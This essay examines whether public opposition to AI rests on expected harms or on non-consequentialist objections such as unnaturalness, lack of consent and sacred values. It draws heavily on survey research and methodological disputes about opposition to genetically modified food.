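# Naturalness, consent and "playing God": moral intuitions in public resistance to AI

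## What counts as a non-consequentialist objection to AI

Public resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from dislike of particular products, such as AI-made pictures or chatbot companions, to demands that companies stop building more powerful systems. Many opponents expect harm, such as lost jobs, wrong verdicts and diagnoses or, at the extreme, systems that escape human control and kill everyone. Others object to the act itself, which they see as unnatural, an overstepping of human limits, the creation of minds that nobody should make, or a gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Earlier disputes over genetically modified (GM) food and human cloning involved the same mixture of motives, and researchers who study attitudes to AI have borrowed some methods from research on GM food.

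Suppose Ingrid and Paul both want AI development to stop. Ingrid expects it to end in catastrophe, while Paul would want it to stop even if it were safe. A pollster who asks only whether they favour a halt will record the same answer for both.

Ingrid's objection is consequentialist. It rests entirely on how likely the various outcomes are and how good or bad each would be. Paul's is non-consequentialist, meaning that it is an objection to an act for what it is or how people do it, and not only for its expected results. Comstock, in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, makes the same distinction between intrinsic objections, to the process of making GM organisms, and extrinsic ones, based on possible harms. He rejects the intrinsic objections and grants the extrinsic ones some merit. "Results" here has to mean the harms and benefits that follow from the act, because if the wrongness of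 the act counted among its own bad results, every objection would be consequentialist.

The words "not only" mean that Paul need not think consequences are irrelevant. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, point out that most non-consequentialist views let consequences count and deny only that consequences alone determine whether an act is right. A moral absolutist holds that the act is wrong whatever its consequences. If Paul would drop his objection once AI promised to end most disease, he is a non-consequentialist but not an absolutist. Inbar, Scott and Rozin, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, describe consequence insensitivity as saying that a practice ought to be prohibited regardless of risks and benefits, which fits only the absolutist position. Supporters of a technology can be absolutists too, if they would allow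 it however great the risks.

Non-consequentialist objections to AI take several forms. Some people think AI violates a sacred value, which is one they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Some object that AI is unnatural because it seems to depart from nature or the normal order of things. Others see it as playing God, or taking on powers they believe humans should not have. Some feel repugnance, a strong revulsion at an act that they experience as a sign that it is wrong. Some are uneasy about making minds, which troubles them in itself. Others object to risk imposition without consent, which means exposing people to a chance of harm they never accepted, whether or not the harm occurs.

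Most of these objections have a counterpart that is about consequences. A person may distrust the unnatural because untried things often turn out to be dangerous, or may be uneasy about making minds because the minds might suffer. Lack of consent is harder to classify, because it is less clear what people would need to consent to if AI posed no danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that even if the AI companies' plans succeed, they are likely to upend the labour market and transform society, and that going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone affected.

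The difference between Ingrid and Paul matters because different things should change their minds. If researchers showed convincingly that the chance of catastrophe had fallen from one in ten to one in a million, Ingrid should soften or drop her demand, but Paul would have no reason to change his view because his objection was never about danger. If most opponents resemble Ingrid, safety research addresses their objection and a bad accident will increase their numbers, but neither will make much difference if most resemble Paul.

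Paul may still respond to evidence. In *No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016), the philosopher Dan Hicks gives the example of a shopper who objects to GM food because people have a right to know what they eat. Her reason, Hicks observes, has nothing to do with risks and benefits, yet a label on the packet might satisfy her. An objector to AI who cares about consent might similarly accept a referendum result. *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, a 2019 talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reported that opposition to engineered food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. Calling an objection non-consequentialist also does not settle whether it is a good one. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, who studies how AI became a moral issue for a minority of people, grants in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable.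 Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that a duty-based objection to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is.

### Why a low risk estimate proves little

There is a tempting shortcut for telling Ingrid from Paul: compare the risk people report with the caution they want. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 2% and still demands a complete halt may seem to have some other motive. The arithmetic does not support that inference. With about 8 billion people alive,

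0.02 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000,000 expected deaths.

Someone who counts only consequences may well want to stop a project with that figure attached. Häggström does the same calculation for a probability of one in a million and still gets 8,000 expected deaths from the release of a single product. He does not treat the result as decisive, because decision theorists dispute whether one may multiply very small probabilities by very large losses in this way. The dispute matters less for a probability of 2%, which is similar to those people face in ordinary medical decisions.

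Let *B* be the value of success compared with stopping, *L* the loss if things go wrong, and *p* the probability of catastrophe. Someone who maximises expected value will want to stop when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *B*/(*B* + *L*). If Ingrid thinks the loss of everyone would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, her threshold is 1%, and a 2% risk is twice what she can accept. Including future generations in *L* lowers the threshold further.

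Economists get similar results from formal models. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner who weighs only costs and benefits would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For higher values of one parameter, the planner either prefers not to build transformative AI or would sacrifice almost all consumption to avoid the risk.

Other people who reason from consequences reach the opposite policy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his "Faust parameter", the highest extinction risk he would accept from continued AI development, at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who already exist and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition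 that will otherwise be fatal. On those terms, even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Häggström, replying to that paper, called such a case for acceleration abhorrent under present circumstances. The policy a consequentialist should want therefore depends on the benefits she expects and whose lives she counts, as well as on the probability of catastrophe.

Häggström warns against applying a 2% limit to each new model separately, because small risks add up to a large one over successive releases. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of survival would fall below 50% by the thirty-fifth.

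### Stipulating that the technology is safe and useful

A more direct way to distinguish Ingrid from Paul is to ask people to assume that the technology works, is safe and brings large benefits, and then ask whether they still object. Ingrid's objection should disappear, and any objection that remains may be non-consequentialist. Surveys often combine these steps in one question, which asks whether something should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

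The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises a version of the test that Simon Friis and James Riley ran for AI at work. They asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, once for AI as it was and once for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of occupations with existing AI and 58% with the imagined AI, which suggests that much of the resistance was about performance. For a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, resistance did not change.

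Resistance to AI that is assumed to be "better and cheaper" is weaker evidence of non-consequentialist objections than it looks, because such AI could still cause harm. A respondent who still opposes automating childcare may be thinking of lonely children or unemployed carers, which are consequences. Riley cautions in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that answers to a hypothetical question may change when automation arrives and people have more at stake.

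A deeper problem is that people may not accept the stipulation. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, ask readers whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Nearly everyone will say yes and be unable to imagine the benefits, yet they object because it harms children. A "no matter what" answer can thus come from someone who sees so much harm that they cannot imagine a harmless case. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* reports five studies in which most apparent absolutists misunderstood the question or could not validly answer it. Absolutism fell to nearly zero once the researchers clarified the wording and screened out people who could not answer.

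The test can also err in the other direction. Imagining a world where the technology is safe and welcome may remove the moral complaint along with the danger. If Paul objects to AI because people haven't consented to it, and he pictures a society that has happily adopted it, he may drop his objection because he has imagined everyone agreeing.

### Varying the probability of harm

Researchers can vary the size of the danger instead of removing it. They might tell randomly chosen groups that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, 2% or one in a million, and compare how many people in each group want a halt. If support for a halt falls with the stated risk, that suggests people object to AI because of its consequences, while support that stays level suggests a non-consequentialist objection.

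The level line is ambiguous. If Ingrid's threshold is 1%, she wants a halt at both 2% and 20%, so an experimenter who compared only those two figures would mistake her for Paul. The stated probabilities therefore need to include some below the thresholds that consequentialists plausibly hold. Respondents may also ignore the stated risk and answer from their own estimate, so the experimenter needs to ask what risk they had in mind.

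Opposition that rises with risk isn't necessarily purely consequentialist, because someone who objects to imposing risk can reasonably object more when the risk is greater. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports an experiment with a similar ambiguity. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI researchers' average support for the project was 0.52 when the description didn't mention safeguards, 0.54 when safeguards existed and −0.60 when there were none. Their unease therefore depended heavily on circumstances, and creating a mind did not by itself turn most of them against the project. But people may value safeguards as a sign of respect for the mind as well as for preventing harm.

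Correlations between perceived risk and opposition are a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* and found that respondents who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They suggest that the likely explanation is strategic necessity, since some people take a technology's danger as a reason for their own side to have it.

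### Holding the risk fixed

The remaining test holds the risk constant and changes only the feature that is supposed to matter morally. For example, two groups could read about the same project with the same 2% risk, but one group is told that a referendum approved it and the other that a company's board did. If the groups judged the project differently, that would show that consent matters to people apart from the level of risk.

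Research on self-driving cars comes close to this design. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews many experiments in which a human driver or a self-driving car causes the same crash. People judge the crash more severe and less acceptable when the car caused it. But people are less outraged by discrimination when a machine is responsible, and when a driver and a semi-autonomous car both fail, they typically blame the driver more.

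The method's weakness is that a moral feature may also be evidence about risk. Unlike one driver's mistake, a mistake by a self-driving car could recur in every car with the same software, and a consequentialist has good reason to object to that. Readers of the referendum version might similarly assume that a project the voters approved was safer. The experimenter therefore has to check that both groups believed the same risk figure. Even if they did, a difference between their answers shows only that the feature has some weight, not whether it would outweigh large benefits.

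A related statistical test compares many cases at once. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) gave 589 Americans descriptions drawn from a list of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Participants ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. The five qualities were relatively independent of one another and together predicted acceptability very accurately. This is consistent with the idea that unnaturalness matters in addition to risk, but the evidence is correlational, and people who already dislike a use may tick every bad quality listed. The researchers partly addressed this problem by averaging the ratings of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it.

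### Opposing uses and opposing development

Nearly all of these studies concern uses of AI, such as automating a job, passing a criminal sentence or keeping a robot as a romantic partner. Ingrid and Paul instead want an end to the development of more powerful systems. These objections don't always go together, since someone can find AI companions repellent without having a view on what the laboratories should build next, or use a chatbot every day and still want the next generation never to exist.

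Strong objections to one use of AI do not reliably extend to similar uses. Jungherr and colleagues asked about six military applications, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much autonomy the machine had. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was related to views on fully autonomous killing, but not broadly to support for the six applications. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this finding may not apply to other uses.

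Few surveys measure both concern about AI applications and support for AI development. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) includes eight questions on the former and a seven-point question on support for "the further development of artificial intelligence". But even that wording covers both a better tumour scanner and a system more capable than any human, and a respondent may welcome the scanner while wanting nobody to build the more capable system.

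## Sacred values, and the case of genetically modified food

Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether opponents of GM food would still object to it if it were safe and useful. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that most American opponents said they would. Critics replied that these people objected because they were worried about harm, that they felt uneasy rather than disgusted, and that many had misunderstood the question. Researchers have since used the same statements to study attitudes to AI, so any weakness in the method applies to those studies too.

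### What makes a value sacred

People trade most of the things they value. For example, someone who loves living by the sea may still move inland for a better job. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) called the values people won't trade "protected values". Other psychologists call them sacred values.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, describe the idea in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution of other goods for the protected one. If someone holds an old forest sacred in this sense, no sum of money makes up for losing any of it. One such person can make a cost-benefit analysis unusable. If a government averages what its citizens would pay to save the forest, and one of them values it at infinity, the average is infinite regardless of the other citizens' answers.

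Baron and Spranca trace these values to deontological rules, which concern what a person may do rather than how good the results are. People who follow such rules tend to show quantity insensitivity, so felling a small forest seems as bad to them as felling a large one. The rules also tend to be agent-relative, meaning that they govern a person's own conduct more than the overall outcome. Baron and Leshner give the example of an investor who thinks he must not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if his purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. Baron and Spranca also expected people with these values to feel a moral obligation, to become angry at the thought of a trade-off, and to persuade themselves by wishful thinking that no trade-off is necessary. Another marker is universalism, the belief that the act would be wrong even in a country where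 everyone accepted it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock put more emphasis on the community. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues quote his group's definition of a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite and transcendental significance", so that its members will not compare it with ordinary goods. Exchanging something sacred for something secular, such as money, is a taboo trade-off. People who read proposals for such exchanges responded with moral outrage and with moral cleansing, which means trying to reaffirm their own commitment to the value.

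Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people who resist a taboo trade-off often give way when someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. A minister who says that a hospital ward isn't worth its cost will cause outrage. If she says instead that closing it will keep another ward open, she presents the closure as a tragic choice between patients, and more people may accept it.

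*Climate solution or corporate co-optation*, a study of American and Canadian opinion on gene editing in farming, proposes that some people find the decision itself intolerable and reject any question that asks them to weigh one option against another. A survey that makes them choose may misrepresent their views.

### Four statements about genetic engineering

In June and July 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin recruited 1,022 Americans online to match the population on age, gender and income. They kept the 859 who passed two attention checks, one of which asked whether they would rather eat a piece of fruit than a piece of paper. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals, adapted from Baron and Spranca:

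1. I do not oppose this.
2. It should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".
3. Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much.
4. It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

Statement 2 measures consequence insensitivity, statement 3 measures quantity insensitivity and statement 4 measures universalism. Scott and colleagues sorted people using only the first two statements. Their "moral absolutists" are categorical opponents, meaning people who oppose the technology and give the consequence-insensitive answer.

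| "I do not oppose this" | Prohibit whatever the benefits and risks | Group | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Disagree | Supporter | 288 |
| Disagree | Disagree | Non-categorical opponent | 149 |
| Disagree | Agree | Categorical opponent | 366 |
| Agree | Agree | Excluded as inconsistent | 56 |

Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetic engineering. Opposition was categorical for 366 people, who made up 71% of opponents and 46% of all 803.

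The 56 people with inconsistent answers suggest a problem with the questions. They agreed both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited whatever its benefits, most likely because they misread something. Participants had to disagree with "I do not oppose this" to express opposition, and such double negatives are easy to get wrong. It is also unclear why 80% of participants gave the same answer to statements 2, 3 and 4. We would expect this if all three reflect a single sacred value, but it could also happen if people used each statement to show how much they disliked the technology.

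This method also doesn't separate people who care only about consequences from everyone else. Paul, who would drop his objection to AI if it promised to end most disease, would disagree with statement 2 and count as non-categorical. Hicks describes people who might agree with the statement but could still be won over. One cares more about who gains and who loses than about the totals, and thinks that a few corporations take the benefits of GM food while farmers and consumers bear the risks. A fairer division of the benefits might satisfy this person. Another objects that industry controls the decisions, and might be satisfied if they were made democratically.

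Scott and colleagues expected categorical opposition to be associated with disgust. They described people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and asked participants to rate their own disgust from 1 to 9. Categorical opponents averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Categorical opponents also scored highest on a general questionnaire about disgust, though by a smaller margin. Anger and disgust both distinguished categorical opponents from supporters, but only disgust distinguished them from other opponents.

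Scott and colleagues tested whether disgust accompanies every strong moral objection by asking participants about fishing that kills dolphins, using the same four statements. Of 789 people with consistent answers, 568 were categorical opponents and 56 were supporters. Participants reported slightly more anger than disgust, and only anger distinguished categorical opponents from other opponents. The researchers concluded that something about GM food, such as its connection with eating or its apparent unnaturalness, makes disgust likely.

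One unexpected result concerns consent. For three of the four foods, participants felt more disgust when the person in the story did not know that the food was genetically modified than when they did. Scott and colleagues suspected that participants were reacting to deception by the companies selling the food, though Hicks points out that the researchers had no data to test this. Deception could not explain all of the study's results, because they were nearly the same when the researchers analyzed only the stories in which the person knew.

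### The safety record and public opinion

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) considered GM food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the US public. Scott and colleagues note that this 51-point gap was the largest on any issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution. The AAAS had stated in 2012 that eating GM ingredients was no riskier than eating those from conventionally bred crops, and independent reviews had found no meaningful extra risk to the environment.

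Scott and colleagues thought moral conviction would explain why people who knew so little about GM food felt so strongly about it. In a 2013 survey they cite, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. But someone who knows little and cares only about consequences can also feel strongly, if she thinks an unfamiliar food is dangerous and sees nothing to gain from eating it. The gap between lay and expert opinion suggests that many people overestimate the danger, but it does not show that they would still object to GM food if they thought it was safe.

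*Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* reports that experts largely agree that the crops regulators have approved are safe, although some European scientists continue to question this. It also finds that consumer opposition remains strong in many parts of the world, especially Europe. When Jauernig and colleagues surveyed 636 Germans, 76% were at least moderately opposed to genetically engineering plants for people to eat.

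It is harder to tell whether opposition is falling. Jauernig and colleagues cite one European Commission survey in which 61% of people felt uneasy about GM food and another, from 2019, in which 27% named it as their main topic of concern. The gap between these figures does not measure a fall in opposition, because a person can feel uneasy about GM food without it being their main concern.

Some of the remaining reluctance may come from a belief that people do not need the technology. Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which more than 13,000 people in 13 countries were less enthusiastic about agricultural technologies than about health innovations. The survey report suggests that people in rich countries see food security as less urgent than healthcare. Bayer's investment arm helped produce the report, and Bayer sells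 GM seeds, so the company has an interest in how the public's doubts are explained.

A review summarised in Neuroscience News' *Confronting ‘Yucky’ Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods* finds that laypeople tend to see GM food as dangerous and of little benefit, but also suggests that much of their opposition has a moral basis. The same person can object on both practical and moral grounds, so it is difficult to tell which explains her opposition.

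### Harm and disgust

Gray and Schein reanalysed the 2013 data and concluded that the data contained no evidence of absolutism. If categorical opponents ignored consequences, their beliefs about the risks of GM food should have little to do with how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, or at least less than among other opponents. But Gray and Schein found that perceived risk predicted support for strict regulation more strongly among categorical opponents, with a regression coefficient of 0.56, compared with 0.41 among non-categorical ones. The coefficient for disgust among categorical opponents was 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

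Gray and Schein squared the coefficients to estimate how much of the variation in support for regulation each factor explained. They got about 31% for perceived risk and less than 1% for disgust, which is the basis for their title's claim that harm predicts moral judgement 30 times better than disgust.

The three psychologists who ran the survey replied that squaring coefficients in this way works only if the predictors are unrelated. People who felt more disgust also tended to see more risk, and in Gray and Schein's calculation nearly all of this overlap went to risk. With a method that divides the overlap between the two, risk accounted for 30% of the variation and disgust for 8%, a ratio of just under four to one.

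The original researchers also argued that Gray and Schein had compared the wrong groups. One of the reanalyses compared supporters of GM food with all its opponents, including people with practical objections, so it could not show what is distinctive about categorical opponents. When the original researchers compared the two kinds of opponent, disgust had 2.7 times as much weight as risk.

These calculations are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Perceived risk better predicts how much regulation someone wants, while disgust better predicts which opponents say that no benefit would change their minds. Gray and Schein accept that disgust predicts who gives this answer, but they think the answer shows only how people see themselves, not how they actually make moral judgements.

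The two sides also mean different things by absolutism. For Gray and Schein, it is moral opposition that does not depend on perceived harm. The original researchers define a sacred value as a refusal to trade, and someone can refuse to trade because the harm seems so terrible, as with child prostitution. This definition answers Gray and Schein's criticism but limits what the survey can show. If a sacred value can rest entirely on perceived harm, the 71% of opponents who gave the categorical answer may not all object to genetic engineering in itself.

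The original researchers suggest that people with strong moral convictions adjust their factual beliefs to match. Someone who already thinks GM food is wrong may easily believe that it is also poisonous, which would explain why perceived risk and support for regulation are most strongly correlated among categorical opponents. But fear of poison could equally make people find the food disgusting. The survey measured beliefs and feelings at the same time, so it cannot show which came first.

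Gray and Schein were also unconvinced by the comparison with dolphins. Only 7% of participants supported fishing that killed dolphins, while 36% supported genetic engineering, so people may have felt more anger about the dolphins simply because they thought the wrong was more serious. The survey also lacked a case that was disgusting but not immoral, such as rotten food that was not genetically modified. People who reported more anger about the dolphins usually also reported more disgust, with a correlation of 0.74, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two emotions.

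### Disgust and unease

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath*, doubted that people who reported disgust were feeling what psychologists mean by the word. In everyday English "disgusting" can mean annoying or objectionable, but they take disgust in the strict sense to involve something like nausea. They asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania about seven unpleasant events, such as stepping on dog poop or touching a stranger's bloody cut. In one session the students rated how disgusting each event was. In another, three weeks earlier or later, they rated more specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they said how far they agreed with restricting GM food, nuclear power and stem-cell research whatever the benefits and risks.

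Students who rated the events as more "disgusting" were more opposed to GM food, with a correlation of 0.25, which replicated the earlier finding. But a combined measure of nausea, gagging and loss of appetite correlated with opposition at only 0.03, while feeling creeped out correlated with it as strongly as the "disgusting" ratings did. Royzman and colleagues interpret feeling creeped out as unease about an uncertain threat. They conclude that sensitivity to possible danger, not disgust, predicts categorical opposition.

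The evidence for this is modest. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in opposition, and the sample was small enough that the margins of error for being creeped out and for nausea overlap. Scores on a questionnaire about moral purity also correlated more strongly with opposition (0.35) than any of the emotional reactions did.

The students who wanted categorical restrictions on GM food also tended to want them on nuclear power and stem-cell research. An explanation based on eating cannot account for this, and some people may be wary of new technology in general.

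*Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) gives another reason to doubt that disgust plays a special role in moral judgement. In its four studies, sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted how people judged moral violations, and sensitivity to disgust also predicted how they judged competence and beauty. A disgust questionnaire may therefore identify people who react strongly to most things.

Two of the original researchers replied that nausea is too narrow a test of disgust. Disgust protects people from infection through the skin as well as the mouth, and six of Royzman's seven events had nothing to do with eating. They also reported a study in which 1,559 Americans, French and Germans chose the face that best matched their reaction to someone eating GM salmon. About 31% chose a disgusted face and 20% a frightened one.

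In *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018) replied that they had never said fear was the main reaction to GM food. Their claim was about people's general sensitivity to threats. They then tested how far reports of disgust depended on the answers people could choose from. Of the 922 people they surveyed, 424 opposed genetically engineering plants and animals for food, 74% of them categorically, which was close to the proportion in the earlier survey.

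Cusimano and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of describing their feelings. When the only options were "angry" and "disgusted", 73.3% of categorical opponents chose "disgusted". When there were twelve options, only 6.7% chose "grossed out", while 27% chose "suspicious" and 22% "worried". When participants wrote freely about their thoughts, 4.3% of categorical opponents used a word related to disgust.

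The fall from 73.3% to 6.7% partly reflects a change of wording, since "grossed out" is not quite the same as "disgusted". But the two-option version clearly exaggerates disgust. Even among people who did not oppose GM food, 54% chose "disgusted" when the only alternative was "angry".

The free descriptions are the most useful evidence here about whether these people care about consequences. About 60% of the categorical opponents wrote only about harm and risk, even though they had just agreed that GM food should be prohibited no matter how small the risks. They may object to the technology itself and find harm easier to write about, or they may never have accepted that the risks could be small.

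### Did people accept the premise?

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* defends the latter explanation. The researchers clarified the question and screened participants, which left almost no categorical opponents. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most were then willing to welcome it there.

Excluding people who say they cannot imagine safe and useful GM food may remove some who hold a genuine sacred value, along with those who are convinced that it is dangerous. Baron and Spranca predicted that people with sacred values would use wishful thinking to deny that they faced a trade-off, and Baron and Leshner found some evidence of this. When asked to choose between cuts to pairs of government programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species, participants said that such choices could always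 be avoided in 23% of cases where they held both values sacred, compared with 12% where they held neither sacred. Someone who says she cannot imagine safe and useful GM food may also be avoiding a conflict with a sacred value.

Responses about the imagined world are stronger evidence because opponents changed their answers instead of dropping out of the sample. This suggests that most opponents' objections depended on what they believed about the actual technology.

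Inbar and colleagues later reported even higher rates of categorical opposition than in 2013. Among 1,599 people in nationally representative samples, 81.3% of American opponents, 87.4% of German opponents and 93.1% of French opponents gave the consequence-insensitive answer. *Repugnance and consequence-insensitivity (in connection to opposition to genetically-engineered food)* (2025) reproduces a passage from their method section showing that they used the original statement again, so the new results cannot establish that people understood it and do not resolve the dispute.

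The data also seem to be older than the criticism. In a talk in November 2019, Inbar and colleagues reported that 53% of Americans were categorical opponents and 12% were other opponents. Categorical opponents therefore made up 82% of all opponents, almost exactly the American figure they published six years later. Their German and French figures match in the same way.

The newer paper provides indirect evidence that people were not answering at random. Categorical opponents were more likely than other opponents to show quantity insensitivity and universalism. They also considered GM food more important personally, were less willing to eat it, and were more willing to support restrictions and take part in activism. But these differences could also have appeared if people read "no matter how great the benefits" loosely, to mean that they were strongly against GM food, since strong opponents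 of any kind are likely to care more and do more.

Jauernig and colleagues also wrote mirror-image statements for supporters, which help to check whether respondents took such statements literally. One was that genetic engineering should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. Few people can believe this literally, since it would mean permitting a technology that was dangerous and nearly useless. Yet supporters agreed with an average of 1.42 of the three mirrored statements, which suggests that some were just expressing approval.

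Opponents agreed with more of their three statements than supporters did, averaging 2.29. The difference remained when the researchers compared opponents and supporters whose views were equally strong, so stronger feelings don't fully explain it. Fewer opponents than supporters were willing to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five (67% versus 79%). Opponents may be somewhat more inclined to follow moral rules, but two-thirds still chose to save more lives.

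Asking people to explain their views in their own words avoids the confusing statement. *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs* reports what people said about editing pigs' genes to prevent boar taint, an unpleasant quality in the meat of some male pigs. About 38% of the opposition came from an objection to any genetic modification, and this objection was usually moral. One participant found it outrageous to change a living being's genes to meet consumer demand. The 38% figure is much lower than the 71% to 93% in the surveys of GM food, but people may not mention every conviction when they explain an answer. Some may also find it worse to alter an animal than a plant.

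### When the harm is small or unlikely

Some people understand the question and still say that no benefit could be enough. Baron and Leshner tested whether such people hold to this when they have to make decisions. They asked 49 internet volunteers to imagine being a US official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from a stomach ache for one in a million people who ate it to the extinction of several wild species. The possible benefits ranged from higher profits for American farmers to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries.

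For each pair of harm and benefit, the volunteers said whether they would approve the wheat at various probabilities, and whether any probability of harm was low enough to be acceptable. Baron and Leshner counted a value as protected when a volunteer would accept the wheat only if there was no harm, or would reject it even then.

If a harm is infinitely bad, any chance of it should also be infinitely bad, because infinity multiplied by even a tiny probability is still infinity. People with protected values should therefore have rejected the wheat at every probability of harm, but they did not. The table shows how often volunteers approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

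| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 85.5% | 43.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72.4% | 28.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.6% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 33.7% | 7.5% |

Approval was much lower at every level of risk among people with protected values, but those values acted as strong preferences rather than absolute ones.

One possible explanation is that people treat a chance of one in ten million as zero, which would leave the value intact. Baron and Leshner therefore ran another experiment, with 52 people and ten issues such as extinctions and child labour, in which they varied both the amount of harm and its probability. Increasing the amount of harm reduced approval about as much for protected values as for others, whereas someone truly insensitive to quantity should treat one extinction and 125 extinctions alike.

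The wheat experiment bears more directly on GM food. The values at stake were mostly about harms such as deaths and extinctions, and very few people objected to the engineering itself. Volunteers called the wheat unacceptable even with no harm in only 4% of cases, and immoral even with no chance of harm in 2%. By contrast, 46% of people in the survey by Scott and colleagues were categorical opponents. The volunteers were a small and unrepresentative group, but they were also considering a specific crop, benefit and harm. It may be easier to reject genetic engineering in general than a particular harmless wheat that would halve child malnutrition.

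People sometimes abandon a protected value after thinking about it more. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, participants tried to think of benefits that would justify several acts they might have ruled out. In the groups that did this for only half of the acts, the share of values they protected fell from 48% to 34% for those acts and hardly changed for the others. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", but most of the values survived the exercise, so the description fits some better than others.

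### Arguments that change opponents' minds

Scott and colleagues also ran a pilot study on whether arguments reduce categorical opposition. They showed 355 online workers ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency and help to end world hunger. Some read the arguments before answering the four statements and others read them afterwards. Categorical opposition was 29% among those who read the arguments first and 35% among those who had not yet read them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and because each person answered the statements only once, it could not show whether anyone changed their mind.

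Moral arguments may work better. A chart in the 2019 talk by Inbar and colleagues shows the percentage of categorical opponents who changed their minds under four headings: playing God, naturalness, safety and "moral counter". The highest figure is 31%, evidently for the moral counter-argument, which the talk's title singles out. The others are between 9% and 18%.

The result, if sound, is hard to explain by worry about safety alone, because reassurance about safety should then have been the most persuasive argument. But a moral argument can also be about consequences. Telling someone that a ban would leave children hungry appeals to her sense of right and wrong and gives her a new reason to think the benefits are large. Even the most effective argument did not change the minds of 69% of categorical opponents.

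## Unnaturalness as a moral objection

Opponents of GM food often call it unnatural, and some people object to AI for the same reason. People may mean different things by "unnatural", and an objection that is reasonable under one meaning can be absurd under another.

### Five meanings of "unnatural"

"Unnatural" can describe something people made, such as a plastic chair, or a living thing they altered, such as maize genetically modified in a laboratory. The second meaning concerns a thing's history more than its contents. Someone who uses the word this way may value a vitamin extracted from oranges more than the same molecule made in a factory.

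"Unnatural" can also mean abnormal, as in an unnatural silence or unnatural warmth in January. People also apply it to acts that go against what they take to be a thing's purpose, such as feeding meat to cattle. It can mean inauthentic too, as with a forced smile, which displays a feeling the person doesn't have.

A thing can be unnatural in one of these ways but not in others. A pacemaker is man-made, but it helps the heart do what hearts are for. A white crow is abnormal, although nobody has interfered with it.

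### Preferring the natural version

Rozin, one of the psychologists who ran the 2013 survey on GM food, tested whether people prefer natural products only because they expect them to be healthier or more effective. In two studies, one with undergraduates and one with a representative group of American adults, he and his colleagues found a substantial preference for natural products, stronger for foods than for medicines. When they told participants that the natural and artificial versions were equally healthy or effective, the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. Most still preferred it even when the two versions were chemically identical.

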